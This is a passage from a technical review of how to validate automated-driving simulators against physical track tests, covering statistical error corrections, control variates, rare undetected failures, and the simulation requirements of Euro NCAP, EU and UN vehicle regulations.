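A simulator with a new renderer or image translator should be treated as a new simulator, because the direction of its error may have changed. Suppose the old version disagrees with the track in 12 of 100 paired tests, with 10 false alarms and 2 cases of false confidence. After engineers add an image translator, there are 3 false alarms and 6 cases of false confidence. Reporting only overall agreement would make this look like an improvement, since disagreements fell from 12 to 9, even though the simulator now misses three times as many real failures.

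After a simulator update, some of the earlier evidence may still be valid. If engineers change only the camera images, an isolated comparison of the brake model with recorded brake commands still holds, but closed-loop comparisons do not, because different images can change when the software brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which claims need new measurements, and for records that link each claim to the versions and comparisons behind it. They also propose an experiment in which researchers change a simulator, repeat all the paired tests or only a selection, and count the wrong verdicts that the selection misses.

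As long as the car and its software are unchanged, engineers can repeat the comparison by keeping the physical results and rerunning only the simulations, which is cheap. But once they use those results to choose or train a translator, a reconstruction or a world model, the results count as calibration data. For a reconstructed street, even a new drive along the recorded path is a weak test. A better test is to drive the real car half a metre or a metre to the side of that path, with parked cars in different places, and check whether the simulator predicts what happens.

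## Drawing safety conclusions from a simulator with a known error

Engineers can include a simulator's measured error, and the uncertainty about it, in their safety conclusions. If they instead only confirm that the error is within tolerance and then treat simulated results as if they were physical ones, they discard most of what they measured. For example, if the real car stops on average 20 centimetres closer to the target than the simulated one, the simulator meets a tolerance of half a metre, but its later results will still overstate the gap to the target by about 20 centimetres. Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020) warn in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* that neglecting errors because they are within tolerance can lead to wrong approval decisions.

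### Correcting the average

Suppose developers want to know how often a car would fail physical tests across a large set of scenarios. The simplest correction is

estimated real average = average of many simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests

In the earlier example of 100 paired tests, the car failed 10 physical tests and 6 simulated ones, so the real failure rate was 4 percentage points higher. If the car fails 5% of another 10,000 simulated tests, adding those 4 points gives a corrected estimate of 9% for the real failure rate.

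This estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, provided the paired scenarios and the others come from the same mix, but a poor simulator makes it less precise. With 10,000 simulated tests, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 pairs, and more simulation cannot reduce it. The 95% interval is about 3.5% to 14.5%. The 100 physical tests alone give an estimate of 10%, with an interval of about 4% to 16%, so the simulator narrows the interval by only 7%.

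The correction can make the estimate less precise. If the physical and simulated results have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times that of the physical results. At r = 0.5 the simulator does not improve precision, and below that the developers would get a more precise estimate from the physical results alone.

### Control variates

Weighting the correction avoids this problem. Let F be the physical result in a scenario, G the simulated result in the same scenario, and β the weight:

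estimate = average F + β · (average G over many runs − average G in the paired tests)

If the paired scenarios happened to be harder than usual in the simulator, they were probably harder on the track too, and the second term compensates for that. Statisticians call G a control variate. Setting β to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the simulator out.

With n pairs and practically unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

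(1/n) · [Var(F) − 2β·Cov(F, G) + β²·Var(G)]

It is smallest at β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Since r² = Cov(F, G)²/(Var(F)·Var(G)), inserting that value gives

(1 − r²) · Var(F)/n

Physical tests alone have a variance of Var(F)/n, so n paired tests are worth n/(1 − r²) physical ones. If there are only k further simulated runs, r² has to be multiplied by k/(k + n). For 100 paired tests, this gives the following equivalent numbers of physical tests:

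| Correlation r | Simple correction, unlimited simulation | Control variate, unlimited simulation | Control variate, 1,000 further simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 | 379 |

In the example, the real and simulated verdicts agree in 92% of the tests, but their correlation is only 0.48. With the best β, 0.60, the estimated failure rate becomes 9.4%, and the 100 real tests give an estimate as precise as 129 would without the simulator.

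Random variation between repeated physical runs also limits the correlation. If it accounts for half of the variance in the physical results, and the simulator reproduces its distribution perfectly, a single simulated run correlates with the physical one at only 0.5. Averaging many simulated runs of each scenario raises the correlation to 0.71, which makes the 100 tests as informative as 200 instead of 133. No simulator could do better, because the remaining variation is unpredictable.

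### Experiments with cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The same driving software drove in the recordings and in the simulator. For intersections, the average closest distance to another vehicle was estimated from 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulated scenes. The estimate's variance was 83% lower than with the 138 real drives alone, and matching that precision without simulation would have required 807 real drives. With that number of simulated scenes, a perfect simulator could have lowered the variance by at most 85%. On curvy roads, the reduction was 70%.

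The correlation at intersections was 0.995, but individual results could still be far off. The published variance implies that the closest distance had a standard deviation of about 12 metres across scenes, probably because some intersections were busy and others nearly empty. With that much spread, the typical error in a single scene is about 1.2 metres despite the high correlation, which is enough to make the difference between a near miss and a collision. The method therefore gives a precise average, but the simulator may be unfit for judging a single close encounter.

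When the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a neural network to predict the real result from the simulated results and features of the scene. They tested this in simulation alone, using open-loop runs to predict closed-loop ones. In one class of scenario, control variates reduced the number of closed-loop runs needed from 715 to 350, and adding the network reduced it to 303. The paired runs used to train the network cannot also be used in the estimate. With a four-legged robot, the network raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6% because 50 of the 200 pairs had been used for training. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) also uses control variates to speed up testing, but derives them from the critical variables of the test scenarios instead of from paired real and simulated runs.

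A closely related method, prediction-powered inference, combines many machine predictions with a few careful measurements. Astronomers, for example, can use a small set of galaxies labelled by people to correct a program's classification of thousands. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the method for robot arms that pick up objects, with simulated trials as the predictions. Their estimate is the simple correction, but they calculated its confidence interval with a method valid for any number of tests.

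| Task | Paired tests | Correlation | Physical tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through intersections, closest distance | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Robot arm, one-task network | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, general network | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Robot arm, general network, easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot, without the extra network | 200 | 0.07 | Under 1% |

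By the formula for control variates, a correlation of 0.72 should save about half of the physical tests, twice what Badithela and colleagues achieved. Part of the difference is due to their more cautious interval. The usual interval can be too narrow because engineers have to estimate the variance and the correlation from the same few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues used one simulator in place of reality, so that they knew the true answer, the control-variate intervals appeared to miss it more often as they added simulated runs. In the extreme case, if 30 pairs agree perfectly, the estimated variance of the difference is zero, and the simple correction seems to have no uncertainty from the pairs.

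### Paired tests without a disagreement

When real and simulated verdicts agree in every test of a small sample, the formula for crash-free miles can also give an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. After 30 randomly chosen paired tests with no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 tests with no disagreement. A single disagreement in 30 tests raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

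The real failure rate can be no higher than the simulated failure rate plus the rate of false confidence. If the car fails 1% of a very large number of simulated tests, the 30 paired tests therefore support a claim that it would fail at most 10.5% of physical tests. But if the car also passed all 30 physical tests, those results alone support a limit of 9.5%, so the simulation has not strengthened the claim.

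Engineers could also use the size of the errors, which verdicts ignore. Suppose the real car stopped 20 centimetres closer to the target than the simulated one on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the simulated car stops one metre from the target, the real car would stop 80 centimetres away on average, which is eight standard deviations from a collision. If the errors follow a bell curve, the real car would practically never hit the target. But this assumes that the bell curve holds for errors far larger than any the engineers have seen. Without that assumption, they can conclude from 30 tests only that at most 9.5% of errors are larger than the largest one measured, with 95% confidence.

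All these limits require a random sample of the intended use. Thirty tests on one dry track don't measure the error in rain, and repeating six scenarios five times doesn't produce thirty independent scenarios. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes random sampling, whereas companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes. Developers can correct for this by weighting the results, if they have tested every condition and know how common each one is in use. Suppose the verdicts disagree in 1% of dry tests and 20% of wet ones, and half of the tests were wet but only a tenth of the driving will be. The average over the tests is 10.5%, but the rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%.

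Differences between two samples can also be hard to notice. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for finding where the mix of scenarios has shifted in road-test data and adjusting the performance figures. Applying it to the difference between simulated and real driving is still future work.

### Predicting the error between tested points

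An average correction is too crude when the error depends on the scenario. Riedmaier and colleagues therefore fit one function to the errors measured in all their paired scenarios and use it to predict the error in each new scenario. They tested a car with lane-keeping assistance on two German roads, basing the tests on a UN steering regulation. For each run, they recorded the smallest distance between the car and a lane marking, and the car failed if it reached the marking.

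They ran 17 combinations of speed and sideways acceleration on the road and in a partly physical simulation, with at least two repetitions of each. They used the area validation metric, but kept the part of the area where the real car was closer to the line separate from the part where it was farther away. For the dangerous direction, they then fitted the error e as a function of speed v and sideways acceleration a:

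e = w₀ + w₁·v + w₂·a

To this prediction they added a margin for its uncertainty:

g = t · s · √(1 + x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ)

Here s is the scatter of the measured errors around the fitted function, t sets the confidence at 95%, X contains the tested conditions, and x is the new condition. The margin grows as x moves away from the tested conditions. A new scenario passes only if the simulated distance minus both e and g is above zero.

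The team applied the correction to 62 scenarios that they had run only in simulation. Without it, the car passed 30 and failed 32, and the correction changed only one verdict. The dangerous errors were mostly zero and never more than 4 centimetres, because the simulated car usually drove closer to the line than the real one, typically by 10 to 30 centimetres. In the 17 scenarios tested both ways, the real car passed 16 and the simulated car only 10. Many of the 32 failures are therefore probably false alarms, which the method keeps because it corrects only for dangerous errors. This is sensible for an approval authority, but a developer looking for defects would also want to correct the pessimistic errors.

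The margin holds for one scenario at a time, so even if all its assumptions are right, the error would exceed it in one or two of 62 scenarios on average. It also assumes that errors scatter evenly around the fitted function, which is doubtful when most are exactly zero. In *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2021), Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues checked a version of the method against known correct verdicts and found that it identified a systematic simulator error across several scenarios.

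### Beyond the domain of validity

Interpolation works when the error changes smoothly between tested points, and extrapolation also requires the same pattern to continue beyond the tested range. Suppose a simulator omits a braking delay of 0.1 seconds and has the car brake at 9.9 m/s² instead of 9 m/s². Engineers who don't know about either fault measure the error in stopping distance at 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h and fit a straight line to the results.

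| Speed | Predicted error | 95% prediction interval | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 2.1 m | 1.8–2.4 m | 2.0 m |
| 100 km/h | 5.5 m | 4.9–6.2 m | 6.7 m |

The interval is wider at 100 km/h but still misses the true error, because it accounts for scatter around a straight line but not for the possibility that the error follows a curve. The engineers could do better here by fitting the stopping-distance formula instead of a straight line. That would not help if the brakes stayed cool in stops from 60 km/h but overheated in stops from 100 km/h, because none of the measurements include that effect.

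Many differences between scenarios are categorical. A leather jacket does not lie between a cotton shirt and a raincoat on any scale, so a sensor error measured with two of them does not predict the error with the third. Coverage also becomes harder as the number of conditions grows. Riedmaier and colleagues varied two, but ten conditions already give 1,024 combinations of high and low values, and most new scenarios will lie outside the region that a few dozen physical tests can enclose. A simulated result outside the domain of validity can still be a reason to run a physical test, but it cannot replace that test.

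### Rare failures that the simulator cannot produce

The hardest errors to account for are those that have never appeared in a paired test. Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians a car encounters is wearing dark clothing on a wet road at night, and the car's lidar misses one in ten of these pedestrians. The car then fails in one of every 10,000 encounters, but the simulated car always stops because its lidar never misses a pedestrian.

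In 500 random paired tests, there is a 95% chance that this failure never occurs. All the verdicts may then agree, in which case the correction adds nothing to the simulated failure rate. If the failure occurs once, the correction adds 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the correct amount. Every such experiment therefore gives a badly wrong estimate, even though the estimates are right on average.

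Control variates do not help, because the simulated results contain no information about when this failure happens. The correlation is zero for this part of the risk, so 500 paired tests give no more information than 500 physical tests. The developers would need about 30,000 physical encounters without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The correlation across ordinary scenes can still be very high, because a failure that never occurs in the sample cannot lower it. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages, and that measuring rare extremes and targeting known kinds of failure are also critical.

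Running more simulations can make the problem worse by making the result look more certain. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) demonstrates a milder version of this in a lane-change scenario, using simulation inputs estimated from data. More runs narrowed the usual confidence interval for the crash probability but did not reduce the uncertainty from the estimated inputs. The upper limit on the crash risk was about 1.5 times as high when the calculation included that uncertainty. Even that calculation cannot account for effects that the model leaves out.

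### Targeted tests and monitoring after release

Developers can look for hidden failures under the conditions most likely to cause them. If they suspect that dark clothing on wet roads is a problem, 30 physical tests under those conditions have a 96% chance of exposing it, compared with 0.3% for 30 random encounters. The failure rate they find applies only to those conditions, so they have to multiply it by the share of such encounters, one in 1,000, before adding it to the overall risk.

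Testing a single component can take even less time. A lidar that scans ten times a second can record 30,000 scans of a dark jacket in 50 minutes, although scans from the same position are too similar to count as independent tests. Engineers can then add the measured misses to the sensor model and simulate their consequences in thousands of scenarios. The DIVP project's measurements of a black leather jacket could be used this way.

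*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a systematic way to assign each test case to a suitable test set-up. For example, a case that depends on reflections from wet clothing could go to a set-up with a real lidar. Some methods for dividing tests between simulation and the road assume that the simulation model is valid, including one reviewed by Riedmaier and colleagues that calculates the best division for given costs.

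Targeted tests depend on somebody suspecting the right conditions. Crash reports, unexplained disagreements in earlier tests and lists of the effects each model omits help, but they will not reveal every combination of conditions. Near misses can warn of a failure that develops gradually, such as braking that gets a little later as the road gets wetter, but they are much less useful for a sensor that works perfectly until it fails to detect a person.

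Monitoring after release covers conditions that nobody thought of, because the cars encounter them as often as they really occur. A fleet that meets 1,000 pedestrians a day would have a 95% chance of experiencing the one-in-10,000 failure within 30 days. But if the software never detects the pedestrian, there is no record of the failure unless the car brakes late, hits someone, or uploads sensor data that a second program examines. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) studies which cautious claims remain justified when such records lack detail.

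Monitoring also cannot detect a failure until it happens. Developers can limit the harm by starting with few cars, low speeds or a safety operator, and expanding only while no failures occur. After 30,000 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 30,000 encounters would produce three failures on average. Doubling a failure-free record of any length could likewise produce up to three failures on average, so a clean record alone cannot show that the next expansion is safe.

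## What regulators, standards and Euro NCAP require

Developers who have measured their simulator's error may still have to persuade an outside organization to accept the simulator's results. Euro NCAP, which rates cars but does not approve them for sale, sets numerical limits on the error. The authorities that approve vehicles for sale mostly judge each manufacturer's evidence case by case.

### Euro NCAP's procedure

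Euro NCAP published version 1.0 of its virtual-testing protocol in March 2025, for use from January 2026. Under the protocol, manufacturers can use simulation to predict how a car will perform in tests of emergency braking and lane keeping. The grid of tests for approaching a stationary car has five speeds and seven sideways positions, and the grid for a crossing adult pedestrian has six speeds and five points of impact across the front of the car.

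Testing every cell on a track would take too long. Connected Automated Driving's interview *How SAFE-UP research supports Euro NCAP’s future vehicle safety assessment* gives the exponential growth of the grid as the reason for considering spot tests and virtual validation. According to CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing*, Euro NCAP also wants to get away from "single point optimisations", in which a manufacturer tunes a car to the known test points, so it now prefers to define a range and test anywhere within it.

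The manufacturer first compares its simulator with its own track tests. For the stationary-car grid, this comparison must include certain corner cells and three to five others. The manufacturer then describes the simulator in a dossier, simulates the grid and predicts a colour for each cell, representing the car's performance there. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, receives the simulated data for them and runs the same tests on a track. Its server calculates the errors automatically. At least 75% of these checks in each group of scenarios must meet the limits, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for that group.

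The manufacturer hands over its simulated data before the physical test, so it cannot adjust them to the result. It must also use the same vehicle, target and environment models throughout, so it cannot tune a separate model for each scenario. But if the comparison fails, it may be allowed to simulate again. It may have seen the physical results by then, so only a match in newly drawn cells would count as validation.

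The limits in version 1.0 are as follows:

| Scenario group | Start of emergency braking (TTC) | Start of collision warning (TTC) | Remaining distance | Impact speed | ISO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road user ahead | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m | ±1.0 m/s | 0.5 |
| Turning across another's path | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | None | ±1.0 m/s | 0.5 |
| Crossing road user | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | None | ±1.0 m/s | 0.5 |

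For emergency lane keeping, the only limit is an error of 0.2 metres in the distance to the lane edge. All these values are in square brackets, which mark numbers that Euro NCAP still had to confirm with more data, but the 75% rule is not. Euro NCAP revises its documents often, so anyone preparing a test needs the current versions. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a companion protocol that includes scoring rules, had reached version 1.2 by July 2026.

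Whether the time limit or the distance limit is stricter depends on the speed. If a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 0.2 seconds too early for a stationary target but otherwise brakes correctly, it stops 2.8 metres too far from the target. The limit of 1 metre on remaining distance is therefore much stricter at that speed and allows an error of only 0.07 seconds in when braking starts. Below 18 km/h, the time limit is stricter.

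Only the ISO score counts in what Euro NCAP calls the extended range. That is a serious weakness, because the score is unaffected by any difference in when the simulated and real cars begin to brake. A simulated car could begin braking half a second too early, or have brakes that are a fifth too strong, as in the earlier example, and still meet the limit.

### Eight checks in one group

Suppose Euro NCAP draws eight cells in which a car approaches a stationary car, all in the standard range. The simulated car brakes as hard as the real one but always starts slightly too early, so every ISO score is well above 0.5. Each error in the table is the physical value minus the simulated one.

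| Check | Speed | Real car | Simulated car | TTC error | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 km/h | Stops at 0.9 m | Stops at 1.1 m | −0.04 s | Yes |
| 2 | 30 km/h | Stops at 0.8 m | Stops at 1.4 m | −0.07 s | Yes |
| 3 | 40 km/h | Stops at 0.6 m | Stops at 1.2 m | −0.05 s | Yes |
| 4 | 40 km/h | Hits at 0.9 m/s | Stops at 0.3 m | −0.03 s | Yes |
| 5 | 50 km/h | Stops at 0.4 m | Stops at 0.9 m | −0.04 s | Yes |
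| 6 | 50 km/h | Hits at 3.0 m/s | Hits at 2.2 m/s | −0.02 s | Yes |
| 7 | 50 km/h | Hits at 4.0 m/s | Stops at 0.2 m | −0.08 s | No, impact speed |
| 8 | 50 km/h | Stops at 0.3 m | Stops at 1.9 m | −0.12 s | No, remaining distance |

Six of the eight checks are within the limits, which is exactly the required 75%, so the simulation qualifies. However, it was too optimistic in all eight checks and failed to predict two of the three real collisions. One of these two, in check 4, counts as a match because a simulated stop and a real impact at 0.9 m/s differ by less than 1 m/s. The limits are the same for optimistic and pessimistic errors, and the 75% rule does not account for how far a failed check exceeds its limit.

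Eight checks are also a small sample. A simulator that is within the limits in 90% of all cells would qualify 96% of the time. At 75% it would qualify 68% of the time, and at 60% it would still qualify 32% of the time. More checks would separate good simulators from poor ones more reliably but would reduce the savings from simulation.

This risk may be acceptable for a consumer rating. The car in the example avoids most collisions, and Euro NCAP would have found the others if it had tested those cells. But the same criteria would be far too weak to support a claim that a driverless car never hits a stationary vehicle.

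### Perfect perception

The protocol lets manufacturers assume perfect perception. Every simulated object is treated as certain to exist and appears as soon as the physical sensors would classify it in their idealised field of view. The virtual sensors need the same positions, ranges and opening angles as the real ones, but manufacturers do not have to simulate images, lidar pulses or radar echoes. They may also simplify the vehicle model, and the simulated braking algorithm only needs to be similar to the one in the car.

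The comparison therefore mainly tests the braking logic and the vehicle's motion. If the real camera recognises a dummy late, the physical check will show a larger error, but only in the cells that Euro NCAP draws. In the other cells, the simulated car will react as if its camera had recognised the dummy on time. The wider time limits for crossing road users also allow some of this delay. At 50 km/h, an error of 0.25 seconds corresponds to 3.5 metres of travel.

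This assumption is easier to defend with standard targets in good light than on the road. According to the Connected Automated Driving interview, driver assistance systems correctly detect, on average, a high share of objects in track scenarios and a low share in real-world ones. A simulator that qualifies under the protocol may therefore predict a result on the track but not whether the same car would brake for a person in dark clothing. Late detection also leaves little time to brake when a child steps out from behind an obstruction, but Version 1.0 includes this scenario only "for monitoring purposes".

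### Credibility assessment in the European Union

Before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle in the EU, an authority has to approve its type. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities assess the ADS. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking.

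Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to arrange on a track or in traffic, but they must show that it is valid for the scenario and correlates with physical tests. They cannot obtain approval with simulation alone, because the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that apply to the vehicle's intended use. These tests include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. An authority could learn more from them by asking for the simulated results beforehand, as Euro NCAP does.

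The regulation calls its examination of the virtual toolchain a credibility assessment. Instead of setting a table of limits as Euro NCAP does, it requires the manufacturer to write a "simulation handbook" that follows a prescribed outline. The examples in the last column are for a simulated emergency stop.

| Topic | What the manufacturer has to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A record of every release, and a stored copy of each version used for approval data | Each simulated stop carries the toolchain's version number |
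| Expertise | Grounds for trusting the people who validate and use the toolchain | Training records |
| Scope | Assumptions, limitations and a justification of the tolerance | Dry roads, up to 60 km/h |
| Data | The origin, quality and coverage of the measurements, and the calibration method | Forty stops measured by satellite navigation |
| Verification | Checks of the code, numerical errors and sensitivity to parameters | Halving the time step changes the stop by 1 cm |
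| Validation | Comparisons with reality, using stated measures and thresholds | Errors in braking start and stopping distance |
| Uncertainty | The expected variability of the results, and its causes | A range for tyre grip |

The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold, and must justify why the threshold is acceptable for the purpose of the test. Validation can cover single models, the sensors or vehicle together with their surroundings, or the complete toolchain. The authority assesses the documents and may itself run physical tests of the complete toolchain. It may overrule the manufacturer on anything except the expertise of the manufacturer's simulation staff.

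The treatment of uncertainty is more demanding than Euro NCAP's. The manufacturer has to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, calibrated parameters and structure, and calculate how far these could shift the result. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, with the deceleration measured to within 0.3 m/s² and the delay to within 0.02 seconds. From 50 km/h, the error in deceleration could add 37 centimetres to the real car's stopping distance, and the error in delay could add 28. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 46 centimetres. If both take their worst values, the total is 65 centimetres.

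Depending on this result, the manufacturer has to introduce "proper safety margins". In the example, it might pass a simulated stop only if the car stops at least 65 centimetres farther from the target than the test requires. Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the size of the margin, subject to the authority's assessment.

The manufacturer can assess the uncertainty in the model's structure by comparing different modelling approaches. If the predictions of a single-track and a multi-body model differ by 30 centimetres, at least one is wrong by 15 centimetres or more. Similar predictions are weaker evidence that the models are accurate, because both may leave out the same effect, such as hot brakes.

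Another provision requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. Taken literally, no finite set of tests can guarantee this, as the hidden lidar failure in the previous section shows. The regulation makes this requirement less strict by treating the assessment as a way to define an envelope within which the manufacturer can use the toolchain, much like a domain of validity. An authority can insist on that envelope, for example by refusing to accept simulated stops from 100 km/h if the validation only covered speeds up to 60 km/h.

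Models and tools fall into three classes: those that need a full credibility assessment, those for which the assessor decides, and those that need none. The class depends on how badly people could be hurt if the results are wrong and how much the results influence the ADS. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance for assessing toolchains.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules without changing the part on simulation. It mainly covers automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Until now, manufacturers of driverless vehicles have been able to use a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The Commission considers it appropriate to lift that limit, starting with valet parking, and adopted additional safety requirements first.

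The new parking tests still depend heavily on physical conditions. Testers place the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and just beyond a ramp. They also place objects with weak contrast or unusual reflectivity in the car's path. A simulator that assumes perfect perception would be of little use for either test. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria based on the regulation's requirements.

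### Driver assistance under UN Regulation 171

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where countries agree on common vehicle rules. Before automated driving, regulators there had already accepted simulation for approving variants of a car with stability control. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) extends the use of simulation evidence to systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024.

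Its fifth annex sets out principles for assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain. The annex's title matches that of the corresponding part of the EU regulation, except that it refers to driver control assistance instead of the ADS. Here too, authorities supplement simulation with an audit of the manufacturer's documentation and physical tests on a track and public roads. The manufacturer also monitors the system in service.

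The wording of each requirement in Regulation 171 affects what a simulated pass or fail can show. Some requirements use "shall" and apply in every relevant test, so a single failure is decisive. Others use "shall aim to" because the system cannot always meet them, so one failed run proves little. For these, a manufacturer would need enough simulated runs to estimate how often the system succeeds and enough physical runs to check that estimate. Requirements that use "shall be designed to" concern the system's design, and an authority may learn more about compliance from the control strategy than from any number of runs.

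### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that has countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* dates the adoption of the global regulation to 24 June.

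Neither rule automatically applied to cars on the road by early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object by the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and must give written reasons if it finds that it cannot.

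The two rules resemble the EU's approach more than Euro NCAP's. In an explanation reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the global regulation as combining virtual, track and real-world testing. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must use credible test methods, including simulation.

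In practice, the authority has to decide whether the toolchain is good enough for the claims that depend on it. The American law firm Sidley, commenting on the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), expects authorities to evaluate whether simulations and other test environments are suitable. They may also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, shortly before the vote the drafters proposed a paragraph that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This is useful because a limitation can disqualify evidence. If a manufacturer states that its lidar model does not simulate the loss of points on dark clothing, an assessor can reject simulated passes with darkly dressed pedestrians without calculating any error.

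That description should also include animals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that an annex of Regulation 185 lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. A toolchain that simulates only people and vehicles cannot provide evidence about encounters with animals such as deer.

An authority can also run confirmatory tests to check claims in the safety case. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the relevant paragraph of Regulation 185. Under that explanation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Virtual tests save time, but an authority that repeats a test in the manufacturer's own simulator also repeats the simulator's errors. Such a test can confirm that the manufacturer reported its results correctly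 and did not leave out awkward scenarios. The authority needs a physical test, or at least an independent toolchain, to check the simulator itself.

Much of the detail will come from a guidance document for both rules. A draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets the legal text beside explanations and examples, and covers the credibility of simulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance is on the forum's agenda for November 2026 and could be adopted in March 2027. Authorities might therefore have the regulation before the agreed guidance on how to apply it.

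Regulators also want common provisions on virtual testing for other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants preferred to base them on the new ADS rules instead of the existing regulation on emergency braking. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still had to agree on subjects including uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills, on which a case-by-case assessment depends most.

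### ISO/PAS 34506

In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for qualifying the environments in which developers test automated driving. It covers whole environments and excludes the qualification of individual models. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) more quickly than a full international standard.

That choice can also catch errors in the connections between models, and it suits set-ups that combine real and simulated parts. But a qualified environment can still contain faults that cancel out at the tested speed, like those of the brake model described earlier. Manufacturers therefore still need to check the brakes, tyres and sensors separately, for example with the ISO comparisons for vehicle handling.

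### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

Fixed thresholds are the same for all manufacturers, and a company knows how accurate its simulator must be before building it. Nobody can relax the thresholds after seeing a disappointing result. A computer can also check whether the results meet them. In its review of 2025, Euro NCAP describes its automated data processing, including the verification of virtual tests, as faster and less prone to errors.

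These advantages are greatest when the tests are standard, the physical version is easy to run and a wrong answer does limited harm. Euro NCAP's tests meet all three conditions, but tests of a driverless car in fog, around hidden pedestrians or at roadworks do not, because many of them have no agreed measure, let alone an agreed limit.

A single limit would also suit some vehicles badly, because the acceptable error depends on the speed and on how close the simulated car comes to failing. In the eight checks above, an error of 60 centimetres was harmless in check 3, while a smaller error in check 4 hid a collision. An assessor can tell such cases apart by looking at the margin in each.

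Relying on judgement has its own drawbacks. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer proposes the measures, the tolerance and the safety margin, and it knows the simulator far better than the authority does. Two authorities could also reach different conclusions about the same toolchain. Because the parties to the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, a vehicle approved by the more lenient authority could then be allowed on the roads in many countries. The planned guidance, with its examples, is meant to make assessments more uniform, but authorities will still need assessors who know how simulators fail.

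Judgement about the tolerance is hard to avoid when approving driverless vehicles, but the whole procedure need not depend on it. An authority could have the manufacturer derive a tolerance for each use from the margin that use relies on, and record the tolerance before any comparison. The authority could then draw the scenarios for the physical checks at random, as Euro NCAP does, and count optimistic errors separately. The EU regulation already requires the manufacturer to define its threshold during the analysis of the toolchain, and it allows the authority to carry out physical tests. Random selection would be a small addition that makes it much harder for a manufacturer to validate its simulator only where it works well.

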